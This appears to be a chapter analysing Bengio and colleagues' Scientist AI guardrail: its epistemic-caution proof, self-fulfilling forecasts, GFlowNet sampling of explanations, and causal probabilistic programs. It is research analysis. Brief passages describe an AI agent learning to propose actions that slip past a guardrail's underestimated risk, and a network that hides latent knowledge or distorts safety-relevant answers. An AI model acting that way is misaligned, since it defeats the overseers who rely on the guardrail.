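| Predictor's answer | Posterior | Failure at level 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
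| 0.96 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 0.96 | 0.91 | No |
| 0.94 | 0.50 | No |
| 0.03 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 0.005 | 0.09 | No |

The third row is by far the largest error in the table, but it doesn't count as a failure because 0.94 is just short of the threshold for confidence. The last row doesn't count either, though it would matter for a guardrail that estimates whether an action will cause serious harm. The Predictor puts the risk at 0.5% when the posterior puts it at 9%. Someone who wants to block every action with a risk above 1% needs a level of 0.01 or lower.

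Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor epistemically cautious at level ρ if the share of questions on which it fails, measured over the questions it will receive in use, shrinks toward zero as training continues. A network that answers 0.5 to everything meets this definition at every level without any training, so caution is valuable only in a system that also gives informative answers. The paper's definition of an accurate Predictor therefore also requires that its answers approach the posterior and that it interpret sentences as intended.

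### The proof and its main assumption

The paper uses "proposition" and "proof" for results that follow deductively from its stated definitions and requirements, and "claim", "argument" and "assumption" for the parts that rest on informal reasoning. It labels epistemic caution a proposition and gives a two-sentence proof.

The argument assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions the system will receive. Under this assumption, both the margin of error and the share of questions on which the Predictor misses the posterior by more than that margin shrink to zero as training continues.

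At level 0.1, every failure has either an answer above 0.95 and a posterior below 0.90, or an answer below 0.05 and a posterior above 0.10. Either way, the two differ by more than 0.05. By assumption, the margin of error eventually falls below 0.05. From then on, in every failure the Predictor's answer differs from the posterior by more than the margin. Questions with such large errors become vanishingly rare, so failures do too. The same argument works for any other level ρ, with ρ/2 in place of 0.05.

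The reasoning is valid, but the assumption is much stronger than the conclusion. The assumption is that the Predictor will be nearly right on nearly all questions, at every probability from 0 to 1, while the conclusion is only that it will seldom make one kind of large mistake. Anyone who doubts that the Predictor's confident answers would be reliable will doubt the assumption for the same reasons.

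The paper offers some support for this assumption. The training penalty is zero only when the Predictor matches the posterior, and any series of Predictors whose penalty falls to zero must approach the posterior. The prior and the data also determine the right answer to every question, including questions about the future. More computing power can therefore reduce the error without new data, and Bengio and colleagues say that this turns the usual problem of generalizing to new cases into a problem of optimization. However, the existence of a best solution does not show that training a large network will find it. Training can also cover only some of the possible questions, and the assumption is about the questions people later ask, which may not be among them.

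Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee concerns the failure rate across all questions, while a user wants to know the failure rate among confident answers. If the Predictor fails on 1% of questions and is confident on 20%, one in twenty of its confident answers is a failure. If it is confident on only 2%, half of its confident answers are failures. Further training is supposed to reduce these failure rates, but the proof does not establish how much training is enough.

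Bengio and colleagues accept that a Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare questions, which they compare to well-established scientific theories failing under conditions nobody had tested. Such questions can become common when someone looks for them, as an AI agent trained to get its actions past a guardrail could learn to propose exactly those actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio called the completely adversarial case "hopeless" for any imperfect guardrail. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, so that developers can keep the agent away from questions where the guardrail is unreliable. The 2026 paper leaves adversarial questions outside its scope.

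### What connects the posterior to the world

The proof compares the Predictor only with the posterior, so it would hold even if the posterior were very bad. In the earlier example, a fair coin landed heads 55 times in 100 tosses, which left odds of about a million to one in favour of a false theory. A Predictor that gave "this coin favours heads" a probability of 0.999999 would match that posterior exactly, so it would count as perfectly cautious even though the coin is fair.

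To rule out such cases, the paper requires at least one causal model in the class to be correct, meaning that conditioning the prior on that model gives the true probabilities of everything the system might be asked about. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of an earlier bound on harm by Bengio and co-workers, examines a similar condition. If the true theory is missing from the class, that bound fails completely, with "no graceful degradation". The proof of epistemic caution still holds when no model in the class is correct, but it then shows only that the Predictor accurately copies a bad posterior.

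As records accumulate, the information they provide about which causal model is correct must also approach what all observable facts together would provide. For example, if the remaining theories about a drug disagree only about its effects on children, whom researchers could study but have not, a million more records about adults would not help meet this condition.

Bengio points out in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that several causal models can fit even unlimited observational data. For example, two quantities may rise and fall together without any sign of which one causes the other. Fornasiere and colleagues want the system to average over the possible models, with no drive to run an experiment that would settle which is right. The system is then less confident where information is missing, provided that the prior gave each model a reasonable weight.

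The last condition is that sentences keep their intended meaning. The Predictor must not confidently exclude the reading the user had in mind unless the data rule it out. For example, "The plant is safe" could refer to a factory or a shrub. If the two readings are equally likely, and the statement has a probability of 0.99 for the factory and 0.20 for the shrub, the answer should be about 0.60. A Predictor that considered only the factory reading would return 0.99. The paper assumes this condition holds and cites the language skills of existing models as support.

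A second proposition, which applies when the data are informative, comes closest to the 2025 claim about "true", "false" and "unknown". For observable statements that someone with enough computing power could deduce from the observed data, the Predictor's answers approach those of a posterior based on unlimited data. This proof also assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior given enough computation.

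### Asking whether a probability lies in an interval

Few practical questions can be answered by deduction. For example, nobody can deduce from today's records whether a proposed action will cause an accident next year. Bengio therefore asks about the posterior itself. Whether the action will cause an accident is uncertain, but the statement "the posterior probability of an accident is between 0.90 and 0.95" is already either true or false, because the prior, the data and Bayes' rule fix the posterior. The posterior has a definite value even if nobody has computed it, just as a distant digit of π does. The argument about deducible statements then applies to statements about probabilities, including the probabilities of things that nobody can observe, such as a person's intentions.

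In practice, a user could reach such a conclusion by leaving a safety margin. Suppose the Predictor's error is at most δ, except on a small share of questions. If its answer is at least δ inside both ends of an interval from *l* to *h*, then the posterior is in that interval:

$$Q(y \mid x) \in (l+\delta,\ h-\delta) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P_n(y \mid x) \in (l,\ h)$$

If the error is at most 0.02, an answer of 0.925 shows that the posterior is between 0.90 and 0.95. An answer of 0.91 does not, because the posterior could be as low as 0.89. If the error could be as large as 0.03, no answer could show that the posterior is in this interval, because the interval is 0.05 wide and the possible values around any answer would span 0.06.

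This limitation is most serious for rare disasters. An answer can show that the posterior probability of a disaster is below 1 in 1,000 only if its error is also below 1 in 1,000. If the error could be as large as 0.02, even an answer of almost zero shows only that the probability is no more than about 2%. Bengio and colleagues give no figure for the error. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he has a recipe for training the system to estimate how far to trust its own probabilities, so that it can reject questions it cannot answer reliably. Those estimates would need testing too, because a network that is wrong about the posterior may also be wrong about the size of its error.

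Calculating a safe interval from a known error takes only simple arithmetic, but the paper calls the result a claim because it depends on the convergence assumption and on the Predictor understanding the statements it receives.

### Answers that change what they predict

Publishing a probability can change the event, as with the forecast of congestion on a road. Suppose a respected forecaster announces a probability *q* that a bank will fail. Worried customers withdraw their money, and the true probability of failure becomes 0.1 + 0.8*q*. After an announcement of 0.9 it is 0.82, and after an announcement of 0.2 it is 0.26. The announcement remains correct only if

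$$q = 0.1 + 0.8q$$

which gives 0.2*q* = 0.1, so *q* = 0.5. This is the only self-consistent forecast. In the paper's notation, with *Q̃* for the answer that the system releases, the general condition is

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big)$$

In words, the released number must equal the Predictor's estimate of what would happen if the system released that number.

Requiring forecasts to be roughly accurate would be a weak safeguard here. The forecaster's error is 0.2 times the distance between *q* and 0.5, so it is never more than 0.1. If errors of up to 0.1 were acceptable, the forecaster could announce any *q*, and its choice could move the bank's probability of failure anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

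A question may also have several self-consistent answers. In an example that Bengio gave to 80,000 Hours, people trust an AI so much that they vote for whichever candidate it names as the winner. A forecast that either candidate will win would then be confident and correct, so trustworthiness alone does not determine the answer. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the scaffold choose the forecast that commits to the least about the future.

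In other cases no answer is self-consistent. Suppose festival organizers take precautions against a dangerous crush only if the announced probability of one is above 0.5. The true probability is 0.1 with the precautions and 0.9 without them. The 2026 paper's rule is to come as close to consistency as possible. The best choice here is 0.5, which leads to no precautions and is therefore 0.4 below the true probability. The convergence assumption concerns the Predictor's estimates, including its estimates of what each possible announcement would cause, and does not make the announced number correct in cases like this one.

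### When the posterior is confidently wrong

Even if the argument so far holds, critics can object that the posterior is a poor standard, and Bengio and colleagues largely agree. Under their definition of honesty, the posterior may be wrong because of false theories, insufficient data or a bad prior. They also say that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant dangers. Their reply does not answer the objection but narrows the claim, so that a "trustworthy" answer is one that faithfully reports what the evidence supports under the chosen prior.

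The argument for trusting Scientist AI's confident answers is that a system that averages over many theories will make fewer confident mistakes than one that fits a single theory. In his 2024 essay, Bengio thought the most serious remaining danger was that the network would miss a plausible theory. Sampling more theories from the same network will rarely reveal the omission. For example, if a theory deserves a probability of 0.3 but the network gives it one in a million, it will appear about once in a million samples.

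Bengio suggested drawing proposals from a second, more exploratory generator and including every theory that people have written down. The system would then miss only theories that humans have also missed. This is a reasonable research plan but not a proof. It also addresses only the network's failure to match the posterior. It would not help if the posterior itself were wrong because the correct theory was not in the class.

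### Unfamiliar questions and the prior

Some AI safety researchers doubt that the Bayesian part of the design adds much. They argue that on questions unlike the training data, a posterior is only as good as its prior. If every poisonous berry in the records is red and contains a certain alkaloid, and every harmless berry is white and lacks it, then "red berries are poisonous" and "berries with the alkaloid are poisonous" fit the records equally well. If the colour theory is seven bits shorter, a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit favours it by 128 to 1. The posterior probability that a white berry containing the alkaloid is poisonous is then 1/129, or about 0.008. If the alkaloid is the poison, that answer is disastrous, even though a Predictor that gave it would have matched its training target exactly.

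The same critics suggest that an ensemble might do about as well as a Bayesian system. An ensemble is a group of ordinary networks trained from different random starting points, and its members resemble a few samples from a posterior. In the berry example, ten networks would probably all learn the colour rule, so the ensemble would do no better or worse.

The two methods differ more when a theory has a small but significant weight. If the alkaloid theory had a weight of 0.05, the exact average would put the risk at 5%, and a guardrail with a 1% limit would reject the berry. Ten independent samples would miss the theory about 60% of the time. But critics argue that a guardrail this sensitive would block almost everything, because some far-fetched theory with a little weight will predict harm from nearly any action.

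Bengio and colleagues reply, in effect, that they would use a better prior, one that covers causal programs rather than the internal settings of networks and favours short descriptions. Bengio's essay adds that causal explanations should get extra weight because they hold up better when circumstances change. This might help with the berries, but only if the prior ranks the alkaloid theory above the colour theory. A rule that redness causes poisoning is also a short causal program. The reply is a plausibility argument. Testing it would mean comparing a trained Predictor with an ensemble on unfamiliar questions, and neither the essay nor the 2026 paper reports such a comparison.

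### Limited computing power

Computing the posterior exactly is impossible for all but tiny problems, so critics ask why anyone should trust an approximation. The paper answers that its accuracy results apply in the limit, with enough data and computation. Before that limit, the Explainer should reduce the error, and users should leave wide margins and withhold answers when uncertainty is large. None of this establishes how much computation is needed to reach a given error, so a system could satisfy the proposition and still require more computing power than anyone will ever have.

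An example from arithmetic shows how demanding the convergence assumption is. Suppose the question is whether the smallest prime factor of a certain 600-digit number ends in 3. The answer is mathematically determined, so the ideal posterior is 0 or 1. If nobody can factor the number, a network might reasonably answer 0.25, since a large prime can end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. That answer differs from the posterior by at least 0.25, but it is not a failure of caution because it is not confident.

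So a useful system might be cautious even when its answers to many hard questions are far from the posterior. The paper's proof would not apply to such a system, because the proof derives caution only from closeness to the posterior. The paper does not argue directly that training makes networks cautious about calculations they cannot perform, though such an argument would be more relevant to real systems.

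### Drifting meanings and unspoken knowledge

Another worry is that the network could learn to interpret a factual sentence as a claim about what people would say. For example, it might interpret "the compound lowers blood pressure" as "experts would say that the compound lowers blood pressure". The two agree in most of the training data but differ when the experts are mistaken, which is when a user most needs the factual answer. This could be an easy shortcut, because the network already has to predict what people say in order to explain the records of their claims.

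Bengio and colleagues expect the variety of the data to prevent this. A factual sentence has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements, contradictions and claims by many different people. A single fact about the compound can explain laboratory readings, patients' reports and journal articles, whereas a hidden second meaning would need a separate explanation in each context. A prior that favours short descriptions should therefore penalize the second meaning. They present this as an argument for an assumption, which they recommend testing with paired factual and reported sentences. The expected penalty depends on how easily the network can represent each meaning, which nobody has measured for a Scientist AI.

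Finally, the network might contain knowledge that never appears in its answers. AI safety researchers call the problem of getting a model to report such knowledge, even when people cannot check the answer, "eliciting latent knowledge." The Scientist AI design helps only as far as the knowledge can be put into sentences, because users can ask for the probability of any sentence. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this solution is partial. The network could contain information that no sentence expresses, or a hidden process that gives coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. Under further assumptions, a separate theorem in the paper bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor of this sort.

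The reply about unspoken knowledge follows from the definition of epistemic caution. A Predictor that answers 0.5 when it could answer 0.99 leaves out information, but it does not make a confident false claim. Bengio considers this sufficient for safety, because people can refuse to take an action whenever the system does not assign a high probability to the action being harmless.

That policy works only if doing nothing is safe. The paper's safety analysis assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option and says that other situations need separate treatment. For example, engineers might ask whether a dam will fail overnight. If the Predictor returns 0.5 even though it has enough information internally to conclude that the dam will fail, it still satisfies the definition of caution, but people downstream may not get a clear warning in time.

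## Training networks to sample explanations in proportion to their probability

A decomposed answer is an average over explanations, so it depends on how often the generator proposes each one. If a cause has a posterior probability of 0.3, a generator that proposes it half the time, or never, produces the wrong average. Scientist AI's Explainer still has no published training procedure. Since 2021, however, researchers, many at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, have trained other networks to propose explanations roughly in proportion to their posterior probability.

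### Sampling without knowing the total

Suppose a houseplant is losing its leaves, and the possible explanations are dry soil, pests or both. Multiplying each explanation's prior by its likelihood gives, say, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.10, gives posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With 10⁸⁰ explanations, nobody could compute the sum, but the product for any single explanation would still be easy to compute. The task is therefore to sample explanations in proportion to these products without computing their sum.

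Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) learn to sample explanations in proportion to their probability. Emmanuel Bengio and co-workers introduced them in 2021 to propose molecules, and *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) contains the general theory. A GFlowNet builds an object one step at a time, choosing each step at random with learned probabilities, until it chooses to stop. Each finished object has a reward. When the objects are explanations, the reward is the unnormalised probability, which is the prior times the likelihood, not divided by the sum over all explanations.

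Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, introduced a condition on whole paths, from the empty starting point *s*₀ to a finished object *x*:

$$Z\prod_{t=1}^{n} P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1}) \;=\; R(x)\prod_{t=1}^{n} P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t)$$

*R*(*x*) is the reward, and *P_F* is the probability that the network takes each forward step. *Z* is the network's estimate of the sum of all rewards, a single number for the whole problem. Several paths can lead to the same object, and the backward probabilities *P_B* divide its reward among them. For example, the network can reach "both" by starting with dry soil and adding pests, or the other way round, and *P_B* can assign half the reward to each path.

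To check the equation on the houseplant, we multiply the rewards by 100, so they are 6, 3 and 1 and *Z* should be 10. We assume the network starts with dry soil 65% of the time and with pests 35%. After dry soil it adds pests with probability 1/13, and after pests it adds dry soil with probability 1/7. Otherwise it stops.

| Path | Probability of the path | *Z* × probability | Reward × backward share |
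|---|---|---|---|
| Dry soil, stop | 0.65 × 12/13 = 0.60 | 6 | 6 × 1 |
| Pests, stop | 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30 | 3 | 3 × 1 |
| Dry soil, then pests | 0.65 × 1/13 = 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 × ½ |
| Pests, then dry soil | 0.35 × 1/7 = 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 × ½ |

The last two columns match on every path, and the network samples the three explanations 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, in proportion to their probability.

A new network doesn't have these probabilities, so training penalizes it by the squared logarithm of the ratio of the equation's left side to its right. Suppose it starts by choosing evenly at every step, with *Z* at 10. The path to dry soil alone then has a probability of 0.25, so the left side is 2.5 but should be 6, and training makes that path more likely. Each path to "both" also gives 2.5 but should give 0.5, so training makes it less likely. Training also adjusts *Z*, so nobody has to supply the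 sum. Whitammer and colleagues prove that if the penalty is zero on every complete path, the network samples exactly in proportion to the reward.

### Why maximizing reward leaves one explanation

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a network to increase its average reward. In the houseplant example, sampling from the posterior gives an average reward of 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, but always proposing dry soil gives 6. A network trained to maximize reward therefore learns to propose only dry soil, even though there is a 40% chance that pests are involved.

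A generator that has collapsed to one explanation distorts any probability computed from its samples. Suppose watering will save the plant with probability 0.9 if the only problem is dry soil, 0.1 if it is pests, and 0.2 if it is both. The correct average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.59, but the collapsed generator gives 0.9 because it samples only dry soil. Drawing a hundred explanations instead of ten does not help, because all hundred are the same, and a user could easily mistake their agreement for strong evidence.

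Collapse can occur even between equally good explanations. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified network that chooses directly among finished outcomes. If *pᵢ* is the probability of outcome *i*, and *aᵢ* is its reward minus the current average reward, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

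Suppose the network proposes three explanations with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two each receive a reward of 1, and the third receives 0. The average reward is 0.8, so the first two are both 0.2 above it. The right side of the equation is then 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04. This is positive, so the first explanation becomes more probable relative to the second, only because it was already more probable.

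If every outcome receives the same reward, every *aᵢ* in Sinha and colleagues' equation is zero and nothing changes, although they say that this argument does not depend on unequal rewards. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) tested equal rewards in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*. They prompted GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, for random whole numbers up to 100, and it produced some far more often than others. They then trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and rewarded all valid numbers equally. The model learned to produce valid numbers, but the bias remained. GFlowNet training almost removed the bias, reducing the KL divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero for a perfect match, from 3.37 to less than 0.0001.

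The important difference is in the goal, not the type of algorithm. Whitammer and colleagues note that reinforcement learning with a suitable bonus for randomness also samples in proportion to reward if only one path leads to each object. Text written from left to right meets that condition.

### Sampling causal graphs

Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, applied the idea to causal graphs. Their network starts with a graph that has no arrows and adds one at a time, and the program rules out any arrow that would close a loop. The reward is the graph's prior multiplied by the probability of the data given the graph. They trained the network with an older condition, detailed balance, which compares two graphs that differ by one arrow. This comparison takes little computation because a new arrow changes only the part of the reward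 for the variable it points to.

Five variables allow 29,281 graphs, few enough to score every one and compute the exact posterior. Deleu and colleagues did this for 20 randomly generated true graphs, with 100 data points each. The network's probabilities for each possible arrow, and for indirect connections, correlated strongly with the exact ones. This is good evidence that the network had learned something close to the posterior, although it doesn't show that the probabilities matched, since a network that halved every probability would have a perfect correlation.

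With 20 and 50 variables, Deleu and colleagues could only compare the sampled graphs with the true one. The network did about as well as established methods, but its results varied more at 50 variables. They attribute this partly to the network not having fully learned the balance condition.

Another test used 853 measurements of 11 proteins in immune cells, for which biologists have a reference diagram with 17 arrows. On a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the seven methods compared scored between 0.48 and 0.55, and the GFlowNet scored 0.54. Its graphs differed from the reference by about 23 arrows on average, whereas a diagram with no arrows would differ by 17. This doesn't show that the network sampled badly, because the reference diagram may be incomplete and the exact posterior might have matched it no better.

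A second protein test is more informative because the network could be compared with the exact posterior. The test used 5,400 measurements, including some from experiments in which biologists had disturbed particular proteins. The exact posterior scored 0.82, the GFlowNet 0.70, and an older sampling method 0.67. So even with only 11 variables, the GFlowNet's results still differed noticeably from the posterior it was trained to match.

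More data made training harder because a large data set concentrates the posterior on a few graphs. A single arrow can then change the reward enormously, and the network has trouble learning such sharp differences. Later work by Deleu's group samples the numerical parameters of the causal model together with its graph. Deleu's thesis, *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), also covers this work.

### Sampling a language model's hidden reasoning

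Hu and colleagues treated a language model's reasoning as a latent variable between a question and its answer. They trained a network to sample pieces of reasoning in proportion to a reward, which is the probability that the original model gives to the question, the reasoning and the correct answer as one continuous text. This probability is easy to compute, but sampling in proportion to it is hard because the model generates text from left to right and cannot condition on an answer that comes later. After training, the network receives only the question and generates several pieces of reasoning. The original model then gives an answer based on each.

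They first tried two writing tasks. In one, the network continued a text with sentences that were likely under the original model, and its sentences were more varied than those from standard search methods. In the other, it supplied the missing fourth sentence of five-sentence stories. GPT-4 rated the coherence of the completed stories at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.7 after ordinary supervised training, 2.4 with prompting alone, and 4.3 for the original stories.

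The other two tasks had right answers. The first was to classify sentences from film reviews as objective or subjective after training on 10, 20 or 50 labelled examples. The second was to add and subtract several numbers with a calculator that handled only two at a time. Training included 50 worked solutions and 1,000 problems with answers only, all with three or four numbers, so problems with five numbers tested whether the method generalized. All results below are for GPT-J, in percent correct.

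| Method | Reviews, 10 examples | 20 | 50 | Sums, 3 numbers | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 61.3 | 61.8 | 65.8 | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised training | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | – | – | – | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet training | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

(For the sums, the prompt contained 20 examples.)

The gains are large when labelled examples are scarce, but averaging over explanations accounts for little of the improvement on reviews. Hu and colleagues started training with a stock of promising reasoning, and without it, accuracy with 20 labelled examples fell from 81.1% to 68.7%. Removing the vote over ten samples as well lowered accuracy by only another 2.8 percentage points.

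The sampled reasoning was not very informative either. It was limited to about five words, and the two most common explanations for subjective reviews, "about a movie review" and "about the movie experience", each appeared about 26% of the time. These phrases may have helped the model choose a label, but they would not help a person check its answer.

Hu and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration. They took the majority vote of ten samples as the final answer for each review, so a 6–4 split and a 10–0 split counted the same. They suggest using the spread of samples to measure uncertainty but did not test this.

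### Larger models

In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied trajectory balance to language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that solve mathematics and programming problems. The reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, and the original model is the prior over solutions. On mathematics, they report average improvements of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO, two common reinforcement learning methods.

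Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) later cast doubt on the explanation for these gains in *GFlowRL*. They replaced FlowRL's learned estimate of *Z* with random noise, and average accuracy went from 35.6% to 36.2%. Accuracy should have fallen sharply if the network had really been balancing its probabilities against the total. FlowRL also failed to match a known target in two tests. Liu, Xu and colleagues gave it an artificial target with three separate peaks, and its samples were spread almost evenly, missing the peaks. Sinha and colleagues tested it on a small grid with four equally good regions, and it put most of its probability on one of them, as GRPO did.

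In GFlowRL, Liu and colleagues estimate *Z* from the group of answers the model just generated for the same question. With this change, they trained a model with 235 billion parameters, on which FlowRL failed to converge. The model averaged 83.4% on mathematics with GFlowRL, compared with 82.4% with GRPO and 81.3% before training. In a separate comparison, a language model rated the variety of solutions from 1 to 5, giving GFlowRL 3.9, FlowRL 2.6 and GRPO 1.2.

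A network can produce more varied solutions without sampling each one in proportion to its posterior probability. Both methods divide the logarithm of an answer's probability by its length, to keep long answers from destabilizing training. If every answer is 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Liu and colleagues' formula balances only when a difference in reward counts 1,000 times as much as intended, so a network that fully satisfied it would behave almost like one that maximizes reward. Liu and colleagues nevertheless call the division a mild approximation when answers have similar lengths.

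Sinha and colleagues suggest a simpler correction, dividing each outcome's reward by how often that outcome appears in the current group of samples. This cancels the advantage that common outcomes have. On the grid, it reduced the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003, but in a four-dimensional version the distance fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

### Explanations that training never finds

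The proof for trajectory balance requires a zero penalty on every path, but training measures the penalty only on the paths it tries. Suppose the houseplant network always proposes dry soil and has learned *Z* = 6. The left side of the equation is 6 × 1 and the right side is also 6, so the penalty is zero, and training doesn't reveal that the network never proposes pests. A real network gives every path some probability, but often gives some paths so little that training never tries them.

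*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) describes a single chain of steps with a large reward at the far end. A new network that continues or stops with equal probability gets through 20 steps about once in a million attempts, and training on the nearer rewards can teach it to stop even earlier. According to *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025), proportional sampling is guaranteed only if the paths used in training cover all valid ones. *Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) reports that the balance conditions can be badly violated on undiscovered explanations even when the training loss appears to have converged. Its remedy is to train several networks that miss different explanations, so that an explanation is lost only if all of them miss it.

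Language models have a version of this problem because many texts share the same opening words. Wang, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*, found that GFlowNet-trained language models tend to settle on a few openings and to write texts that are systematically too short or too long. They attribute this to a reward that arrives only at the end, which gives little information about which early words were good, and to training that often reuses a small set of earlier high-scoring texts. Their method gives partial credit to openings and chooses a more varied set of texts to reuse.

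GFlowNets can learn from paths that somebody else supplies, so people can add explanations the network would never have found. On the sums, Hu and colleagues' network solved 95.2% of three-number problems when it started with 50 worked solutions, but only 22.6% when it started with none, which was less than PPO's 30.6%. People often have no correct explanations to supply for open scientific questions.

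### A reward that prefers the wrong reasoning

Even a perfect sampler will often produce poor explanations if the model that supplies the reward scores them highly. Hu and colleagues give the log rewards for two responses to 8 + 7 + 2 + 7. A response that works through the sum correctly gets −11.72, while one from the PPO-trained model that just copies out the sum gets −2.39. A network that sampled exactly in proportion to reward would therefore write the copy about 11,000 times as often as the correct calculation.

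The GFlowNet solved three-quarters of four-number problems, so on questions like this one it was probably far from its target. Hu and colleagues attribute its success to matching the whole distribution of rewards, which they say protects it from a faulty reward, but these figures do not fit that explanation well. It seems more likely that the 50 worked solutions kept the network close to good reasoning and that training stopped before the reward could change that.

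They acknowledge that the method improves how a model uses its knowledge but does not improve the knowledge itself or fix miscalibration. For the sums, they added three worked examples to the reward model's prompt to make its judgements more reliable. For the stories, they first had to train the reward model on the whole training collection, because none of the pretrained models they tried was good at giving plausible stories a high probability.

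## Language models that write causal models as programs

Hu and colleagues sampled a language model's reasoning as short pieces of text, and the original model still had to judge which answer followed from each one. If the explanation is a program instead, a computer can calculate what follows. A probabilistic program describes how data could have arisen, including the random choices involved, so an algorithm can infer the unobserved parts from the observed ones. The language model uses its knowledge about the world to write the program, and ordinary software does the arithmetic. Bengio proposed writing causal mechanisms as code in his October 2025 slides, and by then cognitive scientists had already built working systems of this kind for small problems.

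### Translating sentences into code

In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) introduced their approach with a tug-of-war tournament, whose rules they wrote by hand as a program. Each player has a strength, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and their own tendency to be lazy. When lazy, a player pulls with half their strength. The team with the larger total pull wins.

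They gave this program and a few sample translations to Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on code. Codex translated each new sentence into a line of code. It turned a report that Josh had beaten Lio into a condition that every simulated tournament must satisfy, and a question about who would win a rematch into a query, which is a quantity to compute. A separate inference engine simulated tournaments at random, threw away those that broke a condition, and answered the query from the 1,000 that remained. This method is called rejection sampling.

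After Josh had beaten Lio, then Alex, and then the two of them together, the engine gave a newcomer, Gabe, a 23.90% chance of beating Josh. With 1,000 simulations, the typical error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the decimals mean little. Codex did not estimate this probability, but it chose numbers for vague phrases, translating "pretty strong" as a strength above 60 and "real slackers" as a laziness above 0.9. "Even working as a team" suggests that Lio and Alex cooperated well, but the code recorded only that they lost. Wong and colleagues offer these examples to illustrate the idea, not to test its accuracy.

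### Observing a result and fixing one

A simpler version of the tournament, with two possible strengths, allows us to work out the answers exactly:

```
strength(player):      40 or 60, with equal chance; the same all day
lazy(player, match):   true with probability 0.25; drawn anew each match
pull(player, match):   strength(player), or half of it if lazy
winner(a, b, match):   the player with the larger pull;
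                       a coin toss if the pulls are equal

observe:  winner(Gabe, Josh, match 1) is Gabe
ask:      is strength(Gabe) 60?
          was lazy(Josh, match 1) true?
          will winner(Gabe, Josh, match 2) be Gabe?
```

There are four equally likely combinations of strengths. If Gabe and Josh are equally strong, Gabe wins half the time. If Gabe is the stronger, he wins whenever he makes an effort (0.75), and also when both are lazy (0.25 × 0.25), which gives 0.8125. If he is the weaker, he wins with probability 0.1875. Once Gabe has won, the probability that he has a strength of 60 is therefore

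$$\frac{0.5 + 0.8125}{0.5 + 0.8125 + 0.1875 + 0.5} \approx 0.66$$

A computer gets the same answer by running the program, say, 10,000 times. Gabe wins match 1 in about 5,000 runs, and he has a strength of 60 in about 3,280 of those.

Now suppose the organizers bribed the referee to declare Gabe the winner of match 1, whatever happened. This intervention, like the gardener soaking the lawn whatever the weather, replaces one rule with a constant, here "Gabe". We keep all 10,000 runs, and we learn nothing about the players from the result.

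| Question | Before match 1 | Gabe wins match 1 | The organizers fix match 1 for Gabe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabe has a strength of 60 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Josh was lazy in match 1 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Gabe wins match 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

We can also combine an observation with an intervention. If Gabe wins match 1 honestly and Josh's coach then makes sure Josh tries hard in match 2, we keep only the runs in which Gabe won and set Josh's laziness in match 2 to "false". Gabe's chance of winning the rematch falls from 0.60 to 0.49. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) count any formalism that separates intervening from observing as a causal framework, and they include causal programs.

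### From a question to a new program

People wrote the rules in the tug-of-war example, but in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), Wong, Collins and colleagues had a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, write a new program for each situation. They call this design a model synthesis architecture and propose it as a theory of how people reason about unfamiliar situations.

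One story adds an unexpected detail to a tug-of-war tournament. Kay beat Avery in the first match but pulled a shoulder muscle, which limited Kay's pulling from then on. The language model first translates the facts and questions into code. It writes the injury as a condition that uses a function with a name like "pulled muscle in shoulder in match", which nobody has defined yet.

The model then writes a paragraph of background knowledge in plain English, naming the relevant variables and describing how they behave. In this story they include strength, effort and injuries, which are rare and weaken a player in later matches. It also lists how the variables depend on each other. For example, a player's effective pull depends on strength, effort and any earlier injury. The model produces eight versions of the paragraph and list, scores them itself, and passes the best one on.

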